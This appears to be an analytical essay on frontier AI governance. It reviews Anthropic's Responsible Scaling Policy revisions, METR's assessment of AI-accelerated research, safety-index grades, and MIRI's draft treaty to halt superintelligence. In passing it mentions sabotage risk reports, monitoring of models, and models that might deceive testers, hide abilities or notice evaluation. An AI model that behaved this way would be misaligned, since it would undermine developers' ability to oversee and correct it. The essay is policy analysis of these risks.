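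This could end badly even if the AI isn't deceptive. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) supposes that a company uses AI agents to produce a large body of research and then an overall estimate of how likely the next model is to be safe. The estimate could be badly wrong even if every piece of evidence was correct. The agents share training data and assumptions, so their mistakes will tend to coincide. If the company treats their findings as independent, it will be far too confident.

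An example with invented numbers shows how much shared assumptions matter. Suppose three studies each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous flaw. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. But if half of each study's 10% comes from an assumption they all share, that chance is at least 5%, which is at least 50 times as high. Adding a thousand more studies with the same assumption wouldn't bring it below 5%.

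Human researchers share blind spots too, but they have different training, and they work slowly enough for others to catch some of their mistakes. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* offers a partly reassuring reply, which is to use automated researchers to test and improve how people evaluate alignment work. For example, researchers could hide known errors in some studies and measure how often different checks find them. This should help a good deal with the kinds of error that people know how to plant, but it can't show how often the checks would miss an error nobody has thought of.

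A developer could accept all this and still argue that automated research is the best available option, because a rival would otherwise build the same system less carefully. That may be true, but it is an argument about competition, and a company that relies on it should tell the public that it is taking a serious risk because it doesn't expect its rivals to stop.

### Grading the companies' strategies

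In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), outside experts grade nine developers in six areas. One of these, existential safety, covers a company's strategy for extreme risks, its internal monitoring and control of its models, its technical safety research, and its support for outside researchers.

The institute collected public documents and survey answers up to 3 June 2026 and gave them to seven experts in AI and governance. The experts graded the areas they knew about against absolute standards, chose how much weight to give each item, and gave written reasons. The institute averaged their grades. For existential safety, Anthropic and OpenAI received a D+ and Google DeepMind a D. Meta, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

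The Future of Life Institute reports that even the top three companies had "no explicit safety strategy" and ranked above the rest because of their research and their support for outside researchers. One panellist called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate." Another criticised the companies' reliance on interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, saying that "detection is not prevention."

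The institute can't verify what companies say about themselves, and its grades may not reflect useful work that companies don't publish. One item also covers whether a company has a credible and detailed strategy, so a developer that deliberately follows Shah's approach will tend to lose marks on it. Someone who agrees with Shah could attribute a low grade on that item to a disagreement about method. The low grades for the area as a whole are harder to explain that way, because iteration depends on monitoring and research, which the panel also assessed.

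The institute isn't neutral about AI either. It is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, and in October 2025 it organised a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that people can build it safely and keep it under control. The index gives companies credit for endorsing the statement, though under information sharing and not existential safety. The institute leaves the grading to the panel, but some panellists also have strong views. In comments published with the index, David Krueger of the University of Montreal called the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous". Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, said that companies had backed away from promises to release new systems only with safety measures that matched the systems' abilities.

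## What happened when AI companies wrote their safeguards down in advance?

In 2023, companies began making promises like the ones Russell described. Anthropic was the first, publishing a Responsible Scaling Policy in September that listed dangerous abilities its future models might have and the safeguards each would require. By late 2026, the company had revised the policy eight times and dropped its central promise. Anthropic has explained these changes in some detail, so its experience is the best available evidence on whether a developer can write down safeguards for AI systems that don't exist yet and then keep to them.

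### The promise of September 2023

An *if-then commitment* is a promise to have a given safeguard in place once a model reaches a given capability. The level of ability that triggers the promise is the *capability threshold*. Someone who expects dangerous AI next year and someone who thinks it is decades away can both agree to such a commitment, because it requires little until a model gets close to the threshold.

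Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use. ASL-2 applied to the models of the time. ASL-3 was for models that could, for example, help people make biological weapons. It required Anthropic to make these models much harder to misuse and their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) much harder to steal. If the company couldn't put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, it would pause development and deployment.

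When it announced the policy's third version, Anthropic (2026) explained that it had defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but deliberately left ASL-4 and above largely undefined. It found it hard to specify the right safeguards for models several generations away, and hoped to fill in the details once it knew more about them. It also suspected that no company could meet the highest levels alone, but hoped that by the time anyone needed them, the world would clearly see the danger and governments would help.

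Anthropic's promise to pause was never unconditional. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Williams and Freund point out that the original policy had an escape clause for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. In the second version, Anthropic widened the clause so that it could lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. The clause was in a footnote, and many readers thought the promise was firm.

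### What the policy achieved

Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. They included classifiers that screen users' questions and the model's answers and block material that could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic says that its Responsible Scaling Policy led it to develop these safeguards and that they proved feasible at a reasonable cost.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped devise this kind of policy in 2023 and later led the work on version 3.0 of Anthropic's, thinks the company's models would be easier to misuse without it. Engineers had to build the classifiers into the company's products, keep their running costs low, and decide which customers deserved exemptions. Much of this work fell to people with other priorities, and having a written goal helped coordinate them. He is less sure that the goal deserved so much effort. He also thinks the results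 on security were mixed, because staff disagreed about what the ASL-3 standard required. The standard was achievable but not very ambitious on one reading, and ambitious but unrealistic on another.

The classifiers are a small success for stating a solution in advance. Anthropic wrote down the result it needed, and its researchers then worked out how to get it, much as the makers of CFCs found substitutes after governments had set deadlines for phasing them out.

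OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's, and Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have followed Anthropic. California, New York and the European Union then began to require the largest developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. These laws mostly let each company decide what goes into its framework. The EU's code of practice goes further, since developers who sign it agree to proceed only if the risks are acceptable, though they make the first judgement about that themselves.

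### Thresholds that were hard to measure

Anthropic expected people to be able to tell when a model had crossed a threshold, but they couldn't for biological weapons. Its models eventually passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But a model can answer questions about viruses without being much use to a novice in a laboratory, so the results didn't show that the risk was high either. The company then supported a large trial in a real laboratory. The results were still ambiguous, and such studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished.

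Anthropic dealt with the uncertainty by switching on the safeguards anyway. More than nine months later, according to Karnofsky, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic had also planned to point to the crossing of an important threshold as evidence that other companies and governments should act, but a developer that isn't sure whether its own model is dangerous won't persuade many others. Karnofsky now thinks it was a mistake to imagine that companies would reach a single threshold early enough to prevent serious risk but late enough for everyone to believe in the danger.

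The threshold for AI that does AI research caused similar trouble. Under the second version of the policy, a model crossed this threshold, called AI R&D-4, if it could do the whole job of a junior remote researcher at Anthropic. The company would then have had to explain how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, hadn't crossed the threshold, but that ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, although it hadn't concluded that the policy required one. Two weeks later it replaced the policy with a version that had no such threshold.

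### Version 3.0 drops the pause

Anthropic published version 3.0 on 24 February 2026. It gave three reasons for the rewrite: the ambiguity of the thresholds, a political climate hostile to regulation, and requirements at the higher levels that a company might be unable to meet alone. On the last point, it cited a report by the research organisation RAND on protecting model weights from the most capable state hackers. RAND concluded that this level of security was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

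The company decided that defining the higher levels loosely enough to be sure of meeting them would defeat the purpose. Instead, it separated what it would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do. It kept the ASL-3 safeguards as a commitment, turned protection against theft by states into a recommendation for the industry, and dropped the promise to pause.

In return, Anthropic introduced two kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public, non-binding goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy, and the company grades its own progress towards them. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, explains how dangerous Anthropic thinks its models are, including some it uses only internally, and why it believes the benefits justify the risks.

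Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, includes a log of earlier changes. The log and GovAI's analysis show how the company gradually wrote down less in advance about future models.

| Date | Version | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 1.0 | Set out safety levels, with a pause if safeguards lagged |
| October 2024 | 2.0 | Replaced tests chosen in advance with a case that a model is well short of the thresholds; widened the escape clause |
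| March 2025 | 2.1 | Dropped a promise to define the tests for each level before building models at the level below |
| May 2025 | 2.2 | Excluded sophisticated insiders from the thieves that ASL-3 security must stop |
| February 2026 | 3.0 | Dropped the pause; added roadmaps, risk reports and recommendations for the industry |
| April 2026 | 3.1 and 3.2 | Clarified the AI research threshold; let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, request outside reviews |
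| May 2026 | 3.3 | Revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| July 2026 | 3.4 | Revised the AI research threshold again; required the company to disclose when it redacts a public risk report |

Some of these changes were sensible corrections. Anthropic found that testing every three months, as the original policy required, left its teams too little time to improve the tests, so it changed the interval to six months. But the company also stopped trying to list the controls that future models would need. In version 3.4, it says it can't yet describe either the tests or the safeguards very specifically in advance. It instead recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that their systems are safe, and concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good argument.

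Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes such an argument. On the danger of misaligned models in important roles, it defends eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. It also lists ways the argument could fail, for example if the company underestimates how often models realise they are being tested. The argument is more informative than a list of controls, but much harder for an outsider to check.

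Anthropic would still delay if it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have a model as capable as its own, or strong evidence that every competitor with such a model could show that catastrophic risk is contained. Neither condition applies in a close race against careless rivals, which is when Anthropic would lose the most by pausing. The company says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but doesn't promise to.

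### Karnofsky's defence and the replies

Karnofsky works for Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, so he isn't a neutral judge. But his arguments for the change don't depend on trusting the company. He doesn't expect a voluntary policy to stop any frontier developer for long, and he would rather developers admitted this.

His main argument concerns the levels that Anthropic had left undefined, which people generally took to require protecting its models against theft by states. Anthropic's leaders thought their models might well cross the relevant thresholds within two years. He saw no way to have that protection in place by then without a pause that could last years, or restrictions with much the same effect. He thinks that a company pausing alone would look deluded, and that its rivals would find it easier to raise money and hire people.

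Karnofsky also argues that the old policy created a bad incentive. If declaring a threshold crossed would force a company to stop, its staff have a strong reason to conclude that the model hasn't crossed it. They may then spend their time arguing that the model is weak or that the safeguards meet the standard, instead of finding out how dangerous the model is. He believes a company can be more candid about risk if it hasn't promised to stop when a threshold is crossed.

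He concludes from experience with the first two versions that public goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable. The classifiers were such a goal, but security against states was not. This is good management advice, but a policy made up of goals that a company can reach without slowing down will never stop it from building something dangerous. Many people had understood the policy as a promise to stop.

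Critics replied that the policy wasn't a commitment if the company could rewrite it. One said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company like Odysseus tied to the mast. He argued that if the company had always meant to reconsider when the time came, it should have called the policy a statement of its current intentions. Others said people had relied on the promise when deciding where to work. Karnofsky answered that he had never regarded a voluntary pause as a main goal and had written about escape clauses from the start. He said he had seen few specifics about who promised what to whom, but he wished the original policy hadn't given such a strong impression of a unilateral commitment.

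Some critics also objected that he treated politics as something a company has to put up with. They thought that if competition was forcing Anthropic to abandon safeguards it believed the world needed, it should say so as loudly as possible and ask governments to stop everyone. Williams and Freund make a milder version of this point. They agree that no developer can solve the problem alone, but say that by its own logic Anthropic should push harder for regulation than it does.

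Their overall verdict is still cautiously favourable. As they see it, Anthropic could instead have kept its promise, paused and fallen behind, or kept the promise on paper and used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to argue that its own models added little to the danger. They prefer openly dropping the promise, partly because they had never thought the company was likely to pause. They regret losing the public pressure that came with the promise, since people will be less alarmed if a leading developer reports unacceptable risk than if it stops work. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises but not the new reports. Reviewers for the AI Safety Index have already accused developers of "moving the goalposts".

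Williams and Freund suggest commitments Anthropic could easily have made, such as a minimum level of staffing or spending for the goals in its roadmap. Such a promise doesn't require predicting what future models can do, and outsiders could check whether the company had kept it.

### A threshold defined by speed

Version 3.0 merged Anthropic's two thresholds for AI research into one, using the earlier definition of the higher threshold, AI R&D-5. Under the July wording, Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI dramatically accelerates progress. Acceleration counts as dramatic if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the normal rate, automated research is plausibly a large part of the cause, and the trend seems likely to speed up further.

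Anthropic explains the doubling with an example in which developers normally use 3 times as much computing power each year and their methods become 3 times as efficient, for an effective increase of 3 × 3 = 9 times. At double that rate, they would make two years' progress in one, an increase of 9 × 9 = 81 times.

This is a demanding standard, and staff could easily misjudge it from their own experience. If computing power still only triples, better methods have to supply the remaining 81 / 3 = 27 times. Since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, researchers would have to make three normal years' progress on methods in one. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much extra work that would take, using a simple model in which research depends equally on labour and on computing power for experiments:

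speed of progress on methods = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

To triple the speed without more computing power for experiments, researchers need 3² = 9 times as much labour. If AI made them only 4 times as productive, methods would improve at √4 = 2 times the usual speed. The year's total would be 3 × 9 = 27 times, which is one and a half years' progress and well short of the threshold. Cotra herself estimates that Anthropic needs about ten times the labour, because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. She stresses that this is very uncertain.

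### November 2026

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and helped develop the idea of responsible scaling policies, had already reviewed Anthropic's February risk report. It concluded in May that the section on automated research didn't adequately support that section's conclusion (METR, 2026). It found that Anthropic's survey of how staff used its models provided little evidence about the risk, and that the argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

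Between August and October, METR staff interviewed Anthropic employees about fifteen times and examined internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, but didn't test those models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the staff took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models.

They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't have surprised them. Their main analysis, which used a score combining many benchmarks, gave 1.9 times the earlier rate. Other reasonable analyses of the same data gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up.

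Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, because it could help other developers go faster. That concern is reasonable if the evidence shows how to speed up AI research, but the redactions leave outsiders least able to check the company's judgement on the threshold where a mistake could matter most.

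METR also criticised the August risk report. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the report's public and private versions. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2, and it said the overall speedup might plausibly have exceeded 2. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

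Anthropic's wording was defensible, since the company thought its central estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but it left out an important doubt. Karnofsky had argued that people would report risks more honestly once a bad result no longer forced a pause. In August a bad result would not have forced a pause, yet the public still got a more reassuring account than the outside reviewers did.

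The company changed its position within days of METR's assessment. In early November it told investors, in a document for its planned stock market listing, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November it published an assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, hadn't met the threshold, though it called this uncertain. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes an amendment from the next day, in which the company said that it had now met the threshold. It said it based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

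The two statements are consistent because the policy covers progress that Anthropic expects as well as progress it observes. This is sensible, since a company that waited for proof of a doubling might find that AI research had already sped up much further, just as the biology studies finished too late to be much use. But an expectation is even harder to check than a measurement.

In February, Anthropic's leaders thought the company had a reasonable chance of crossing such a threshold within two years. It crossed one in less than nine months. Under the old policy, as Karnofsky and many others understood it, Anthropic would then have had to secure its models against theft by states or stop. Under the new one, it can continue without slowing down, but it must pursue the goals in its roadmap, such as ambitious security projects and closer monitoring of its own AI development. It must also get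 an outside review of any risk report on such models that it heavily redacts.

### Why did the original promise fail?

Anthropic's experience could mean that nobody can specify safeguards far enough ahead, that nobody can tell when a threshold has been crossed, or that companies have too little reason to keep costly promises. Each explanation has a different remedy, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

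In 2023, Anthropic couldn't specify safeguards for its most advanced models, and it still can't, at least for alignment. Its current policy asks for evidence that models lack dangerous goals, but nobody yet knows what evidence would be enough for a system that can deceive its testers. Not knowing what to specify is a weaker explanation for what happened to security, because RAND had described in some detail what protection against the best state hackers would involve, so Anthropic knew roughly what it had to do. It dropped that standard from its own commitments because it couldn't meet it alone and still compete.

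There is strong evidence that the thresholds were hard to measure. Biology trials gave ambiguous results. Anthropic admitted it relied on subjective judgements about automated research, and it revised its definition of the automated research threshold three times in six months. The problem may be getting worse. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a METR study of public models, concludes that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure.

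But a company can still act when it is uncertain. Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards without knowing whether its models needed them, and it declared the research threshold met in November while the estimates were still far apart. Both times it chose the cautious option, and it could do so without halting its work. A promise to pause whenever a model might have crossed a threshold would have been measurable enough, but keeping it would have cost the company much more.

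Incentives best explain why Anthropic kept some promises and dropped others. It has maintained the safeguards it could keep while staying competitive, and gave up the commitment that could have made it lose its place among the leading developers. Anthropic itself argues similarly that if one developer paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's first filing for investors as claiming that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves AI that improves itself. A company that believes this has a powerful reason not to stop at the threshold for automated research.

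Anthropic changed the policy before the promise fell due, so nobody knows whether it would have paused, or whether a pause would have moved governments as the critics hoped. The company might also have kept a promise that somebody else could enforce. Its board can change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and outside reviewers have worked largely on terms that the company set. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), who reviewed another part of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that Anthropic had the right to redact their review or veto its publication, but did neither.

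The governments that signed the Montreal Protocol could tighten their commitments without putting themselves at a disadvantage, because the limits also applied to their competitors. Anthropic's policy bound only Anthropic, and the company removed the most demanding commitment when it reviewed it.

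## Is "do not build it" a solution that can be stated now?

A ban that covered every developer would avoid both of the problems that undid Anthropic's promise to pause. No company would fall behind by obeying it, and nobody would have to describe safeguards for a model that doesn't exist yet. The ban's writers would have to know what they want to prevent, but that is much easier than knowing how to align a superintelligence. So "don't build superintelligence" looks like a complete answer that people can already write down, and MIRI has tried to write it down as a treaty.

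### MIRI's off-switch and draft treaty

MIRI's *Take Action* urges governments to set up an "off-switch", meaning the agreements, policies and physical infrastructure they would need to shut down dangerous AI projects in time. According to MIRI's *The Problem*, this involves identifying who is developing AI, tracking the hardware, restricting advanced development to a few secure sites, and deciding in advance who can order a shutdown and how.

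A government could want all this even if it thought superintelligence was harmless. MIRI's examples of smaller accidents include a burst of misinformation from bots during a health emergency, and an internet slowdown caused by AI systems stuck in loops with one another. MIRI hopes these uses will win the off-switch more support than an outright ban would get. But it also wants governments to use the switch soon. Its research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% if governments don't respond aggressively in the near term.

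In November 2025, four members of MIRI's technical governance team published a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The United States and China would lead a coalition that other countries would then join. The treaty would limit AI training, with the limits set in floating-point operations, the single arithmetic steps that chips perform. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) goes through the treaty's fifteen articles.

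| Subject | Main terms |
|---|---|
| Aim | No signatory builds superintelligence or lets anyone under its jurisdiction try |
| Training | A ban above 10²⁴ operations; approval and monitoring between 10²² and 10²⁴; a ban on further training of existing models above 10²³ |
| Research | Bans or controls on work that would make general AI much more capable, make it much cheaper to train, or help people evade inspection |
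| Hardware | Owners move any cluster bigger than 16 top-end chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) to a monitored site |
| Decisions | An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, acts unanimously |
| Enforcement | Sanctions and similar pressure; in an emergency or as a last resort, targeted cyber or military action |
| Revision | A review every three years; a technical body can change the limits for up to 30 days in an emergency |
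| Withdrawal | Twelve months' notice, while the others make sure the departing state can't go on to build superintelligence |

Companies already train models with far more computation than the treaty would allow. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, was the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, ten times the limit, and about 30 models had exceeded that number by 2025. People could keep using those models under the treaty, but nobody could train another on that scale. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous. Governments could therefore ban training above a limit without knowing how to align AI, but they would have to guess at models' capabilities to set it.

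A limit on computing power also wears out if researchers keep improving their methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. After *t* years, a run at the legal limit would therefore do as much as a run of this size does now:

10²⁴ × 3ᵗ operations

Since 3 to the power of 2.1 is about 10, a legal run would match today's 10²⁵ runs in just over two years. After ten years it would match a run about 59,000 times the limit. Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed by a factor of 7.2, or nearly two years' progress at the average rate. So Scher and colleagues would restrict research as well, though they say this is normally a bad idea. They think such restrictions are feasible partly because only thousands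 or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute.

They believed the treaty would have been technically sufficient if states had adopted it at the time, but warned that it should take effect before AI could automate much of AI research. After that, governments would have to control the use of existing models as well as the training of new ones, which would be more invasive. Thirteen months later, that point is much closer. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and that November Anthropic declared that its own threshold for AI-accelerated research had been met. The November 2025 draft may already be too weak by its drafters' own reasoning. People can write a prohibition in advance, but they have to keep revising it if they delay adopting it.

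### Who has to prove what?

MIRI defends a halt by comparing AI to a bridge. An engineer who is highly uncertain whether a bridge will collapse shouldn't let vehicles cross it. MIRI thinks that experts trying to predict where AI is going are mostly guessing, and that it would be absurd to apply a laxer standard to something that many scientists think could kill everyone.

The analogy shows that ignorance is a reason for caution, but it assumes that the engineer has a safe alternative. Cowen denies that there is one for AI, claiming that standing still is not an option. A driver who waits on the bank is also unaffected if someone else crosses, whereas a reckless AI developer anywhere could endanger everybody, so developers all over the world would have to stop at once. Finally, the engineer can resolve the uncertainty by calculating the loads and inspecting the steel, while AI developers have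 no agreed way to resolve theirs.

David Chapman, a former AI researcher, reaches a similar conclusion for different reasons in his online book *Better without AI*. He thinks AI might end the world but is more likely to destroy people's ability to make sense of it, as governments and companies act on advice that their leaders can't understand. He says people have come up with a few dozen reasonably detailed and plausible scenarios that end badly, and none that ends well. He thinks people should shut AI down unless somebody finds a specific path to a good outcome and people can gain some confidence in taking it.

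Chapman's count is weak evidence about probabilities. Cowen pointed out that disasters are easier to describe than well-functioning societies, so writers will produce more disaster scenarios whatever the real odds are. Alexander's objection to counting scenarios also applies here. The four ways for humanity to survive that Cappelen and colleagues found don't supply the sort of path Chapman is asking for, because they are categories such as "alignment works". His argument is better understood as a claim about who has to justify themselves. *Stop AI* makes that claim more bluntly. It concedes that nobody knows whether the feared harms will happen and argues that this is exactly why people shouldn't take the risk.

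Few earlier technologies would have met Chapman's standard. Nobody in the 1450s, including Johannes Gutenberg, could have described a specific path from the printing press to a good outcome. Chapman's rule applies only where people can already describe plausible disasters, but he counts disasters far short of extinction. That could include the press, because a well-informed bishop could have foreseen that cheap books would spread heresy and shake people's shared beliefs. MIRI's version of the rule handles this case better, because nobody had reason to think a printing press could kill everyone.

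The atomic bomb would have failed either version of the rule. By 1945 physicists could describe how an arms race might destroy civilisation, and nobody had a very convincing plan for avoiding that. Governments built nuclear weapons anyway, and the world has since gone eighty years without a nuclear war, though it came close in 1962. Whether this shows that the rule is too strict depends partly on how much of it was luck.

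Other technologies do have to meet a burden of proof. American law has required drug companies to show that a new medicine is safe before they sell it since 1938, and to show that it works since 1962. The biologists at Asilomar asked for something similar and soon had enough evidence to relax their restrictions. In Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, Alexander describes David Manheim's proposal for an AI agency modelled on the drug regulator. The agency would approve small systems with little scrutiny and watch the most advanced ones closely. Drug companies can meet the burden because they can test a new medicine on a few volunteers first. Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about whether AI developers could do the same. Developers could meet a demanding standard in stages if good behaviour in weak systems is strong evidence of how more powerful ones will behave, but otherwise the standard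 amounts to a ban.

### How would states come to agree?

The draft treaty describes in great detail what to prevent, but countries would still have to sign it, and Scher and colleagues admit that the political will doesn't exist. A similar proposal is to dismantle the whole supply chain for AI computing, which a commenter on *Stop AI* called basically impossible.

MIRI replies that people say this about many policies "right up until it suddenly isn't" true. A crisis, a near miss or a surge of public concern could quickly change governments' minds, and they would then need a text to negotiate from. Meanwhile, governments could start with easier steps. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacking critical infrastructure, and begin tracking chips and research at home. They would then open channels between senior officials and notify each other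 of major training runs, and only later negotiate limits that inspectors could verify.

The early steps are plausible. The harder step is for the United States to give up its lead, which Scher and colleagues list among the drawbacks of their plan. Governments could agree to protect the ozone layer partly because industry expected to have substitutes for CFCs. The draft similarly lets companies keep using existing models and build narrow systems for purposes such as medical diagnosis, but a government that wants superintelligence for military power won't see those as a substitute.

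Abecassis, who helped write the treaty, compares it to a defensive alliance and points out that former enemies have formed such alliances against an urgent common threat. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union did so in 1941. But by then German troops were deep inside Soviet territory, so nobody in Moscow doubted the threat. Officials in Washington and Beijing still disagree about whether superintelligence is a threat, and some worry more about their rival having it.

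Enforcing the treaty would also be dangerous. Signatories could attack a facility in a country that never joined if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence. The treaty would require them to limit the damage, explain themselves publicly and stop once the work stopped. MIRI argues that states which understood the danger of superintelligence might resort to force anyway, so rules would make war less likely. That may be true, but a mistaken strike on a nuclear-armed state's data centre could lead to mass death.

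A halt can be an actionable solution even if no government is willing to adopt it, but the lack of will makes it less likely to save people. Someone choosing what to work on has to consider both.

### What would end a halt?

A halt alone does not solve the technical problem. MIRI and its allies accept this and want to use the time to solve it, so they have to say when developers could start again. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute organised the Statement on Superintelligence, a one-sentence call for a ban, most of which is about when to lift it. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that the signatories ranged from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton to the political strategist Steve Bannon. The institute has counted more than 71,000 signatures.

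| Proposal | Condition for going ahead |
|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | A "broad scientific consensus" that developers will do it safely and keep control, plus strong support from the public |
| MIRI, *The Problem* | At minimum, a scientific consensus that people can build it without destroying themselves |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Open to debate; might include years of success in alignment research, consensus that the methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a single project under global monitoring |
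| *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* | International confidence that people can control the technology, with the necessary governance in place |
| Chapman | A specific path to a good outcome, and some confidence in taking it |

Of the statement's two conditions, public support is easier to define than scientific consensus, because pollsters can measure it. It might come before scientific consensus does, or never come. Mowshowitz reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that the organisers' own poll found 64% of people agreed with the statement and only 5% supported the status quo. For scientific consensus, the statement doesn't specify who counts as a scientist, how many may dissent, or how sure they have to be. Someone who wanted a permanent ban could always find a dissenter and say there was no consensus, while a government that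 wanted to build quickly could appoint a panel that would agree with it.

The draft treaty comes closest to setting a checkable condition for ending a halt, because outsiders could examine a record of solved alignment problems. But that record would come from systems too weak to take over, and people disagree about how much it would show about stronger ones. People could therefore start a halt without the technical answer, but they would need much of it to end the halt. *Stop AI Now* admits this, arguing that nobody even knows what people need to figure out, and that solving alignment as most people understand it might not be enough.

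MIRI thinks the work could take several generations of researchers. Scher and colleagues concede that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but they would prepare for a long one because nobody knows how hard alignment is, and it may take longer than a short pause allows. If a type of system turns out to be inherently unsafe, the halt would have to be permanent. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* openly accepts that possibility.

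This objection weakens the case for a halt less than it may seem to. The biologists who paused their work in 1974 also stopped before anyone had worked out the rules for resuming it. But a halt with no agreed conditions for ending it is easier to oppose, because governments can't tell whether they are committing to five years or fifty.

### The price of waiting

*Why I'm not doing PauseAI* gives two reasons to keep developing AI for now. A pause would give up the benefits of better AI, and it would leave safety researchers with no advanced system to work on. AI Impacts lists a related argument that safety work may go best just before the dangerous system arrives, so developers should get as close as possible to building it and then stop.

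Scher and colleagues argue that developers cannot reliably predict when a model will gain a dangerous ability, so a plan to stop at the last moment could easily overshoot. Delay also makes a halt harder to enforce, since companies keep making chips and governments may build secret data centres. Researchers could still study today's models under the treaty, and its technical body could authorise some training for safety research. That would have been enough for Chen and colleagues' work in August 2026, but not for learning how the next, stronger generation of models behaves.

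The lost benefits could be enormous. About 60 million people die each year, out of about 8 billion alive. Suppose, very generously, that superintelligence would prevent every death from the day it arrived. Counting only people alive today, a one-year delay would then be worth it if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than

60 million / 8 billion = 0.75 percentage points.

To be justified, a twenty-year delay would have to lower the risk of catastrophe by 20 × 0.75 = 15 percentage points if superintelligence would prevent all deaths, or by 1.5 points if it would prevent only a tenth of them. MIRI, which puts the risk at 90%, could justify a long halt even on the first assumption. Someone who puts the risk at 5% could then justify a delay of only several years, because no delay can lower the risk by more than 5 points. Counting future generations would strengthen the case for waiting,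 provided the delay reduces the risk.

A halt could also take away some of people's freedom, because it would give governments new powers to monitor data centres and researchers, which an authoritarian leader might abuse. Scher and colleagues think the present course is worse for freedom, since one to ten people might end up controlling an aligned superintelligence. They propose narrow powers, transparency and control shared among several countries. These would help, but the two governments with a veto over the treaty would also have the most to gain from bending its rules.

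### Anthropic asks for an option to slow down

Anthropic, itself a frontier developer, has supported part of MIRI's programme. On 4 June 2026, it wrote that the world would benefit from being able to slow or pause frontier AI development so that alignment research and society could keep up. It promised to help build the systems that companies would need to check that their rivals had stopped. Anthropic expects that it would slow down or pause if those systems existed and other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

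This is close to MIRI's off-switch, although Anthropic doesn't necessarily think anyone should use it now. Saying "expect" is also weaker than promising, and Anthropic has dropped one promise to pause. But Anthropic would give up much less by keeping this version, because its rivals would have to stop as well.

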